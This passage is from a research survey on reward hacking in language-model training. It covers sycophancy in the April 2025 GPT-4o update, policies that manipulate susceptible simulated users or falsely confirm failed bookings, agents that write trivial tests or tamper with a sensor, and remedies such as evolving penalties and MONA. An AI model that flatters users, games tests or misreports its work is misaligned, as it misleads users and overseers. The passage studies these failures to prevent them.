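A more direct repair is to train the preference model to prefer replies without the habits that the policy exploited. Baldo and colleagues had at least eight replies from earlier training for each of many counselling prompts. For each prompt, they took a reply that the old preference model had scored in the top quarter and that showed none of the listed habits, paired it with a reply that showed at least one, and marked the first as preferred. This produced about 15,000 new comparisons, half as many as in the original training set.

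The retrained preference model was right on 78.61 per cent of the test comparisons, compared with 78.48 per cent for the old one. When the researchers trained a new policy against the retrained model, MindEval scores rose and fell as before.

Accuracy could stay almost unchanged even after a successful repair, because the test set consists of ordinary replies, few of which accumulate habits the way an optimised policy's replies do. For the same reason, the test set could not detect the original weakness.

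Baldo and colleagues report that the habits that appeared after retraining were mostly different from the first set. One new habit, almost the reverse of the old ones, was to end the conversation without any warmth in a reply of a word or two, such as "Night." Most of the original habits had involved padding, and a scorer trained on 15,000 pairs in which the padded reply lost might well start to reward brevity for its own sake.

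But the two lists overlap more than "mostly different" suggests. Both include "stacked multi-part questions", restating the patient's words before a question, and explaining at length why a technique works. The policy seems to have found new exploits while keeping some that the extra data was meant to remove. New exploits have to be corrected in repeated rounds, but the persistence of old ones suggests that 15,000 comparisons were not enough to correct even the known errors.

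Another approach is to update the scorer at every training step. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* using the policy's internal activations, but the labels come from the scorer's own rankings.

### Penalties written during training

Dynalize, the method Baldo and colleagues propose, subtracts penalties from the preference model's score without changing the model itself. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the outputs that scored above their group's average, since training already discourages the rest. If it finds the same habit under at least two prompts, it writes a short description that a judge could check on a single reply. A second pass discards descriptions that duplicate an existing penalty, and at most one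 new penalty takes effect each time.

A smaller language model then checks every output against the current list, and the reward becomes

proxy score − 0.5 × number of penalised habits in the output

A penalty stays on the list as long as some sampled outputs still trigger it. Proposing and updating happen in the background, so they don't hold up training.

The penalty is 0.5, and under the Bradley–Terry model a gap of that size means that people would choose the higher-scoring reply about 62 per cent of the time. If a habit raises the proxy score by 0.3, the penalty turns that gain into a loss of 0.2 and training starts to remove the habit. A habit that raises the score by 0.8 still has a net gain of 0.3. This may be part of the reason why some of the most common counselling habits persisted at low rates until the end of training, while several rarer ones vanished within a few steps.

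Replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as they had without penalties, then became less common once a penalty for them took effect. In the fiction task, the penalties covered villains who adopt the hero's view after one short speech and plots that escalate to a cosmic scale. Another penalty covered garbled text, including stray non-English characters mid-sentence, which had appeared in stories that scored above their group's average.

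| Benchmark | Training reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | Preference model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| MindEval | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench | Preference model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| EQ-Bench | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties slowed the decline and also improved the best checkpoint in both tasks, so a developer who stopped ordinary training at the right moment would still have ended up with a worse policy. Even with penalties, scores slipped a little after the peak. The method also kept MindEval scores high in the longer conversations, and it beat ordinary training against the retrained preference model.

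Nobody knows yet whether patients or readers would notice the difference, because language models judged both benchmarks. The main judge, GLM 5.2, also wrote the penalties. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Late in training, the policy with penalties led by 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2, so the lead is unlikely to be simply a result of GLM 5.2's bias towards its own standards. Some concern remains because half of the lead on MindEval came from natural communication, the criterion closest to what the penalties target. The policy with penalties was also ahead on the other four criteria, by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

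The list of habits is also not neutral, because the model that writes the penalties is told that length inflation, stacked questions and formulaic openings are typical things to look for. This may be one reason those habits turned up in every counselling run.

A more basic limit is that the method acts on a habit only after it appears twice in a sample of 32. A harmful reply that the policy gives to one patient in a thousand would almost never appear there. The penalties also depend on a judge that reads the text of a single output, so they work better against visible habits than against false statements or advice that does harm months later.

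### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI met a related problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy.

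OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 1.5 points higher on user feedback. With weights of 0.7 on the main signal and 0.3 on user feedback, the flattering reply scores 0.25 points lower overall. With weights of 0.5 on each, it scores 0.25 points higher. Training now favours the flattering reply, although neither signal has changed and each may be as accurate as before.

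The update did well in evaluations on fixed sets of questions, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive results, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such trials, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to training. A policy trained to earn approval will probably earn it in the trial too. The testers' unease was one of the few pieces of evidence that came from neither a fixed benchmark nor users' immediate reactions.

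Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when the trial numbers looked good.

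This explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company called it an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported that the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. The cause is better documented than in the previous case.

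An optional "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as frequent per reply in that setting as elsewhere. Investigators compared training outputs for the same task and found that, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined, the reward meant to encourage the nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

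Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy setting, but as mentions of the creatures became more common there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the setting. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for later training, which reinforced the pattern. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool against mentioning the creatures.

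The goblin mentions resemble the "galactic" stories more than they resemble the flattery of April 2025. Presumably nobody had wanted a model that mentioned goblins everywhere, so a scorer had rewarded a word that merely tended to appear in playful writing. The flattery is harder to explain as a misreading of what people prefer, because the people who received it often liked it.

### How preference training amplifies flattery

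The mean-score rule that predicted the robots' failures also applies to flattery, where the outcome is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues also ask when people's comparisons lead a preference model to score agreeing with the user above correcting them.

In some pairs of replies, one endorses the user's mistake and the other corrects it. For each such pair, P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average of log(P/(1 − P)) over these pairs equals the mean score of the agreeing replies minus that of the correcting replies. When this average is positive, weak optimisation increases flattery.

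Counting which side wins more often can give the wrong answer about whether optimisation increases flattery. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 60 per cent of raters prefer the agreeing reply, while in the tenth, 99 per cent prefer the correction. Agreement wins most pairs, but the average log-odds in its favour are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak optimisation reduces flattery. A few excellent corrections can outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement, provided that the raters see them.

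Shapira and colleagues tested how often real preference models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and either added a user's wrong belief or had the user challenge a first answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Public preference models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

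As the scores predicted, drawing more samples in best-of-n made the selected answer more likely to flatter the user on questions where agreement scored higher, and less likely on the others. Preference training therefore need not increase flattery, and on most of these questions it should have reduced it. Yet over the whole set, the model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

Raters might favour agreement because they find a supportive reply more pleasant, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as when a user presses a thumbs-up button.

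They also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase, a fixed amount λ subtracted from the score of every reply that endorses a false belief. Let M be the average of exp(r/β) over one type of reply, as in the robot experiments. Then

λ = β · log(M(agreeing)/M(correcting))

whenever this is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose the base policy agrees with a mistaken user 20 per cent of the time and the ratio of the two averages is 1.5. Ordinary optimisation raises agreement to about 27 per cent. Subtracting λ divides the weight of every agreeing reply by 1.5, which returns agreement to exactly 20 per cent and leaves the relative weights within each type unchanged. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the result is the closest to the ordinary optimum in KL divergence.

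No experiment has yet tested the formula, and it needs a detector that can recognise agreement with a false belief. The detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it could learn to endorse the user through tone or selective emphasis that the detector misses. The correction also only returns flattery to the base policy's level, which may already be too high.

### When approval is a poor guide

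A preference model can fail because it predicts people's preferences wrongly, or because it correctly predicts their approval but that approval is a poor guide to what is good for them. One way to tell which has happened is to show the optimised outputs to the people whose choices trained the model. If they dislike the outputs, the model's predictions were wrong, and training it on more comparisons should help. If they like the outputs, the problem lies in what they approve of, and a more accurate model will reproduce it more closely.

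By this test, "galactic" stories are probably a misreading of what people prefer, at least for anyone who has to read several. The counselling habits are less certain, because the psychologists did not rate the late replies and may have really liked some of the things the penalties discourage, such as careful restatement. Flattery largely reflects a real taste rather than a misreading.

Two experiments with 1,604 people in total show that what people approve of can differ from what benefits them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had about half of the participants read an AI's reply to an invented personal conflict, and the other half discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each study randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic AI or one that did not simply take their side.

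| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Invented conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A preference model trained on these ratings would have correctly learned that people value such replies. The study measured people's stated intentions, not whether they later apologised, and the effect was much smaller when the conflict was their own. Still, users did not reliably rate flattery lower.

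*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to find real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

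Ratings were well below average, however, where users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. Ratings were still above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who believe something false have no reason to complain about it, so approval seems to be least informative about harms that people cannot see. These are correlations, since each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

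A trained preference model need not show this pattern. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations that invited disempowering replies, such as confirming a dubious belief or making a moral decision for the user. They then used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best of up to 32 samples. This selection did not reduce the share of disempowering replies or raise it much. The training had apparently offset the tendency of immediate approval to favour such replies, but had not led the model to score them low enough to make them less common.

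### Different treatment for susceptible users

A policy that can tell users apart can use different styles with different users. In an early experiment on this, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, personal decisions and politics, and the policy replied only once or twice in each.

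In the therapy conversations, some users gave positive ratings when the policy encouraged a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use, while the rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation came with a short description of the user. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users and to behave properly with the other 98 per cent. This happened even when the description did not call the user gullible.

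A minority this small can have this effect because training finds the best reply for each context. In the exponential formula for KL-penalised training, the optimal replies to a prompt depend only on the scores of replies to that prompt. If a description reveals which kind of user is present, the majority's good judgement therefore doesn't protect the minority. Rarity affects training only by limiting how many examples the policy learns from. It also makes the behaviour harder to detect, since a check of randomly chosen conversations would find it in at most one in fifty.

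Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little or no change, even in some models trained entirely on susceptible users. Adding ordinary safety data to the training on therapy conversations improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The booking conversations involved a different weakness, which any user could have. When a booking tool failed, users could see only what the policy wrote. They gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the policy learned to report that the booking had succeeded. These users had sensible preferences but lacked the facts, and they rated the conversation before the trip, when they had not yet discovered that the booking had failed.

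Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the policy began to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The evolving penalties of 2026 could have the same problem, because they also rely on a language model to recognise bad behaviour in text. Penalising an obvious tactic can leave a subtler one as the best way to get a high score.

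The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour in these situations, so the experiment shows how such approval affects training but doesn't measure how often real people give it. It also provides little evidence about long conversations. The researchers tried optimising over up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the policies were not significantly more harmful than those trained over one or two. They took this as a sign that their training method was too weak at that length, and expected manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improved.

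## Rewarding each step by foresight instead of by later results

In most of the conversation experiments, training scored one reply at a time, so a policy gained nothing from a reply that would help only later. Agents that work through many steps can fail in another way, by taking an early action that looks harmless but makes it easier to get a high score later without doing the task. In *MONA* (short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a training rule for this kind of failure. Under this rule, the agent is trained to optimise only one step ahead, and foresight comes from an overseer, a person or model that judges each action.

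Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call an exploit multi-step if it needs at least two steps to earn its high reward. Flattery is a single-step exploit, because one reply earns the reward. Developers usually deal with exploits by noticing them and changing the reward, as with the penalty for replies that begin with "Okay". This fails when nobody can detect the exploit. MONA could still work in that case, because it removes the later reward that made the early action worthwhile.

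### How MONA assigns credit

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with everything that follows:

ordinary credit for action t = average of (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and T is the last step. Many versions give later rewards slightly less weight. Because an action is credited with the rewards that come after it, one that earns nothing by itself can still get a lot of credit for what it makes possible. This is how a policy learns to plan ahead, including how to set up an exploit.

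MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's judgement:

MONA credit for action t = rₜ + Aₜ

The approval Aₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing the action's results. The policy still carries out whole episodes, but the training program then splits each episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and makes each action more or less likely based only on that sum. The policy can still learn long plans, provided the overseer recognises how each step helps.

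Suppose a policy first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer rates the tests, and the program's reward is the share of those tests it passes.

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's rating of the tests | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share of its own tests the program passes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary credit for writing the tests | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| MONA credit for writing the tests | 0.8 | 0.6 |
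| Share of independent tests the program passes | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they add 0.3 points later and lose only 0.2 immediately. MONA favours the thorough tests. When the policy then writes the program, a trivial program would fail most of these tests, so the reward for this second step favours a real solution.

Under MONA, the overseer in this example only has to rate the thorough tests higher than the easy ones, by any margin. It doesn't have to detect an exploit. Under ordinary training, the margin would have to exceed any extra reward the easy tests lead to later. If the overseer preferred the easy tests, MONA would also teach the policy to write them.

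### Two tasks for language models

Farquhar and colleagues ran this task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 649 programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved the problems too well for training to improve it. A second language model rated each test for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

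After about 500 training steps, the ordinary policy was writing the same trivial test ten times, then code that passed it without solving the problem. It scored higher than the MONA policy on the tests it had written but lower on independent tests. This pattern held on average over ten runs of each method.

The reward weights strongly favoured the exploit. The rating of the tests counted a tenth as much as the code's reward, so the ordinary policy could lose about 0.1 points for bad tests but gain up to 1 from easier code. The weight matters much less under MONA, which never trades one step's reward against another's.

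Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a podcast interview with one of MONA's inventors, raises a more basic doubt. A trivial test can be correct, so an overseer that checked only correctness would rate it as highly as a good one, and MONA would give the policy no reason to prefer either. Lindner replied that the rating model probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He considered this a fair imitation of a person who can't fully judge the tests but finds ten identical ones odd. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show how MONA behaves when the overseer rates trivial and good tests equally.

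In the second task, the policy had to summarise an invented loan application and then accept or reject it from the summary alone, without using the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly that score. Ordinary training exceeded it, although a monitor that penalised any reference to nationality found almost nothing in either policy's summaries. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply lowered the ordinary policy's score but not the MONA policy's.

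The monitor contributed little to this result. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the ordinary policy behaved much as before. The first step also did not reward useful summaries. Lindner told Filan that this did no harm because the applications contained only five to ten relevant facts and the summary could repeat them all. He expected performance to drop somewhat with long applications and short summaries, where the overseer would have to judge which facts mattered.

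### Varying the horizon in a grid world

Both language tasks have only two steps. To study longer exploits, Farquhar and colleagues used a four-by-four grid in which a policy has up to 50 moves to push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box pushed in adds 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. A sensor is meant to end the episode after the first box, but the policy can tamper with the sensor and score twice. The second point offsets the penalty for up to a hundred extra moves, so a policy that plans far enough ahead will tamper.

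The overseer's approval for each action was the reward that a second policy, which always did the task as intended, could expect to earn after that action. Tampering brought this second policy no closer to its goal, so tampering earned no extra approval.

The researchers could also set the training horizon anywhere between MONA's one step and the full 50. An action gets credit for rewards within the horizon, and the overseer's judgement covers later effects. When the overseer's approval was accurate, a one-step horizon was enough to produce the intended behaviour. Tampering appeared once the horizon was long enough to include the reward from it. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, policies trained with short horizons often couldn't do the task, but some longer horizons still produced good behaviour without tampering. Lindner put the workable range at roughly five to fifteen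 steps. This range narrowed as the noise increased, because a policy needs more foresight of its own to make up for a poor overseer.

In a modified grid where tampering took more moves, longer horizons were safe. A developer wouldn't know in advance how many moves the shortest exploit takes, so they would have to use a low estimate.

The clearest figures come from a neural network trained with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data released with the original experiments, that after ordinary training the network tampered in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. After MONA, it tampered in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. When MONA training started from a policy that always tampered, the policy abandoned the exploit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA can also remove an exploit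 that a policy has already learned.

Shortening the horizon doesn't always reduce reward, however. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample with two paths. The first gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second gives −1, 10 and −100. A policy that looks one step ahead takes the first path, for a total of 91. Over two steps the paths total −9 and 9, so a policy that looks two steps ahead takes the second path and ends with −91. Similarly, a short-sighted policy can take the first step of a long exploit if that step happens to have a high immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't guarantee safety in general, but they argue that such accidents should be rare.

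### What the overseer may take into account

Approval must not depend on what an action actually leads to, or later rewards will still influence training indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by having a frozen model make the decision from each summary and using the result as approval for that summary. The decisions depended on nationality again, even though training was still short-sighted.

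They describe a range of ways to produce approval, from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the policy continues, without seeing what the policy does.
3. A stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the prediction.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the result counts.
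5. The policy finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts.
6. The policy finishes the task in reality, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

They expect the second to be right in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they could not have carried out. The third already has a weakness. Traders in a prediction market might realise that a summary will lead to a high score and bid accordingly, without telling anyone that the score would come from using nationality.

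The researcher Richard Ngo raised a similar objection in 2020, before MONA existed. An overseer who imagines the future may approve of an action because its result looks good, without noticing that the result is bad. In the interview, Filan said that MONA is safe if the overseer doesn't foresee the high score, or foresees both the score and the bad way of getting it. It is dangerous when the overseer foresees the score but not how it comes about. Lindner agreed but thought that people would seldom be in this position.

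A learned overseer, such as a value model trained on final scores, can predict success without representing how it comes about. It would approve an early step in an exploit if such steps had usually preceded high scores. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains language agents with predictions of this kind, crediting each action by how much it changes the predicted chance of success. This improved performance on five benchmarks, but it would not satisfy MONA's condition, because the predictor learns from outcomes.

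### Good plans that the overseer can't appreciate

MONA also rules out plans that would have worked when the overseer can't see why they would. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. They say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go, this would only make the agent play worse, because the rules define winning. But when the reward may be wrong, a plan that nobody understands may be either brilliant or an exploit, and MONA rules out both.

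Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example overstated how much rewarding foresight would limit performance. Commentators found move 37 unusual but did not dismiss it, and Lee took it seriously. Some openings that programs discovered were harder to appreciate, but people could often see their merit after following them for about ten moves, in a game that typically lasts 200. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgement of positions, to measure how far the program could surpass the amateur.

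If approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after the action, the best policy under MONA is guaranteed to earn at least as much reward on average as the expert, from any starting point. Imitating the expert could at best match the expert's reward. The guarantee covers only the measured reward, which may be wrong.

Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose exploits people could still mostly detect and correct. They proposed it for much more capable systems, or for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures is unacceptable.

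### Exploits within a single step

Approval is itself a proxy score, and MONA trains the policy to maximise it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the policy has no incentive under MONA to influence later states and rewards, but it still has one to influence the approval of its current action, which it could do by making the action look more useful than it is. Letting the policy explain its action first may help the overseer but also gives the policy more opportunity to mislead.

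The researchers reply that MONA turns a hard problem into an easier one, because a single step offers fewer ways to cheat than a sequence and can't take the overseer far into unfamiliar situations. In the programming task, both methods sometimes produced code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. A penalty on long programs stopped this, but the researchers already knew which behaviour they were trying to prevent.

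Earlier cases suggest that single-step problems may not be so easy. The stories about galactic empires and the replies that began with "Okay" came from policies that optimised one output at a time. Lindner told Filan that training on single responses is, in a sense, already MONA. The rule therefore does not protect against ordinary overoptimisation of one answer.

In the mathematics experiments that scored each step, MONA would have removed the reward for padding a solution, because each step would have been credited only with its own score. It would still have rewarded discussing a problem over solving it, because the scorer gave discussion higher scores.

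### Where a step ends

The protection MONA gives depends on how much a policy can do in one step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on. A step might be one turn of dialogue for a chatbot, or one request to a server for an agent on the web. An agent that writes and runs programs can do a great deal in one step, and a long program can contain an entire plan.

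Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps safely shorter than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. Similarly, Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model can neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't undo. A developer might let an agent work on a research task for an hour and then judge its approach, instead of waiting a day for the result. To set that limit, the developer has to estimate what the agent can do in an hour and revise the estimate whenever the agent improves. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the safe step for strongly superhuman systems may be very short, and that its size is uncertain.

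### Learned overseers and long tasks in 2026

The approval in the grid world came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which no developer would have in practice. Heath tried replacing that policy with two small classifiers. One predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, the other predicted whether it belonged to the exploit, and the reward was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the trained policy never tampered but did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes.

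This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and the policy seldom accomplished anything, so it had few chances to exploit anything. Most settings also had only one run. A classifier that recognises the exploit presumably needs labelled examples of it, whereas MONA's main attraction is that nobody has to recognise the exploit.

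Other recent work on agents gives later results more influence. *T1* (2026) trains a computer-terminal agent by passing the final reward back over the whole interaction at full strength. The method relies on careful reward design and on filtering out exploitable tasks. The paper warns that rewarding each passed test can lead an agent to prolong its work. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assigns credit to each step after the result is known. Both methods are meant to identify which steps earned the final reward.

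Longer tasks seem to give agents more opportunities to exploit their rewards. *SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking by coding agents as a gap, which was at worst 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. More capable models had smaller gaps. The benchmark measures program length, not the number of steps in the exploit, so it doesn't show how much of this reward hacking MONA could prevent.

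Learned models must be able to judge long tasks if they are to act as overseers. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on pairs of trajectories in which agents used software tools. The best model chose the better trajectory 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy dropped sharply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and several models then did worse than chance. Some overlooked a safety violation at the end of a long series of harmless turns.

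These results support MONA's premise that single steps are easier to judge than whole trajectories, although the judges saw finished work and did not have to predict anything. An overseer must still read the history to judge a late step, so long tasks remain a problem even when each step is short. MONA also depends on foresight to rank actions. The closest evidence on this is from *From Outcomes to Steps*, where a value model could predict total reward well overall but still become less reliable at ranking actions, especially far from the end of the task.

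Some of the judges' errors would also carry over to single steps. Wang and colleagues found that judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that simply answered. A policy trained on that approval would learn to make such calls at every step. *OmniStepBench* (2026) reports an audit of a language model's scores for agents. In 143 cases, the model gave a positive score that the evidence did not support, often because it had mistaken plausible text for completed work. MONA's overseer is especially vulnerable to this mistake because it must approve an action before the results show whether the work was done.

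## The agent that looks for the plan its evaluator rates highest

MONA trains an agent to look one step ahead and leaves the foresight to an overseer. A plan-grading agent has the opposite design. It searches over whole plans, aiming to find the one its evaluator scores highest, and carries that plan out. The dispute over whether to build such agents rests more on arguments and theorems than on experiments.

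### Inferring what someone wants, then searching for it

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal from three participants in a training programme for alignment researchers, describes a design of this kind. It assumes that the first very capable AI will resemble EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The design has four parts:

1. A world model learns to predict the agent's observations.
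2. An "Agentometer" searches the world model for the operator, the person whose wishes count, and estimates what policy that person follows.
3. A "Utiliscope" works out which utility functions could explain that policy. A utility function here gives a number to any sequence of world states.
4. An action selector searches over action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and picks one whose predicted states have high utility.

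The evaluator learns from what a person does and not from comparisons, but it has the same role as a preference model.

The Utiliscope assumes that people's goals are fairly simple and that people are fairly good at achieving them. It gives each candidate utility function U a weight:

weight of U ∝ 2^(−length of U in bits) / (share of random policies that do at least as well as the operator, judged by U)

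Suppose one random policy in 1,000 would get the operator as much tea as the operator actually gets. The method then multiplies the weight of "wants tea" by 1,000. A rival utility function might treat every spilt cup as intended, so that only one random policy in a million does as well. The method multiplies that function's weight by a million, but ten extra bits of description cancel its thousandfold advantage over "wants tea". Listing the spills would take far more than ten bits, so the method treats them as mistakes, not goals. According to the proposal, developers would probably have to tune the balance between simplicity and competence by experiment.

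The paper raises serious objections to its own design. A search for competent agents may find chess programs, evolution or even thermometers, whose goals are simpler than a person's. The Agentometer would also need to list the computations that run inside a neural network, and nobody knows how to do that. It may also be wrong to describe people, even roughly, as maximising anything they would endorse. In that case, the inferred utility function would have maxima that the operator would reject, and the action selector would search for those maxima.

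### Diamonds and ratings of diamonds

*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (Turner, 2022) argues that better evaluators will not fix such designs. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds, and they build one that looks for the plan with the highest rating for diamond production. That agent is aiming for a high rating, so it has a reason to make diamonds only when that is the best way to get one. If another plan would fool the evaluator into giving a higher rating, the agent has a reason to find it.

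Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about plans that she would evaluate as working hard. Both versions of the son behave alike while young. As the second becomes cleverer, he learns what sways his mother's judgement and looks for plans that exploit it. He will keep working only if the plan she would rate highest involves hard work, so her judgement would have to be sound on every plan he could imagine, which is an extreme demand when plans are long.

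The argument holds even if the agent tampers with nothing. The evaluator may be a function inside the agent's own planner, and it fails whenever it scores a plan higher than it should.

Anyone who picks the best-looking of several options has probably overrated it. This is called the optimiser's curse, and it is a mild version of this problem. Turner thinks the curse is tolerable in ordinary life. Someone choosing among three research projects may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, but the error will be small. The curse becomes severe when a search covers every possible plan, or when the searcher deliberately looks for plans that are overrated.

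### An agent that values diamonds

Turner's alternative is an agent with values, or shards, which he defines as influences on its decisions. A person who values candy has thousands of small tendencies, such as looking for candy when hungry and grabbing it when it is in view, and would still value candy without any one of them. Two students may both value school although one cares slightly more about grades and the other about learning. By this account, values don't have to be exactly right in every situation, because they direct the agent's search and nothing searches for the input that activates them most strongly.

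An agent that values diamonds would still evaluate plans, but only as a means of getting diamonds. Turner assumes that it can think about its own thinking. Suppose it considers searching among plans that involve simulating a hostile superintelligence, which might persuade it that a worthless plan is excellent. It can predict that this search would not lead to many diamonds, so it works on its manufacturing process instead. It may still overrate a plan by accident, but it has no reason to look for plans it would overrate.

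Turner argues that the agent would foresee that becoming more intelligent could bring the problem back, since it would then consider more options. It would avoid becoming clever in a way that led it to deceive itself, because that would lead to fewer diamonds, and its developers would want it to avoid this for the same reason.

He sketches such a planner in code. It starts with a plan to do nothing and samples five changes to it. It predicts the consequences of each change and adopts the first one that would produce more diamonds by the agent's estimate. It repeats this until it finds no improvement.

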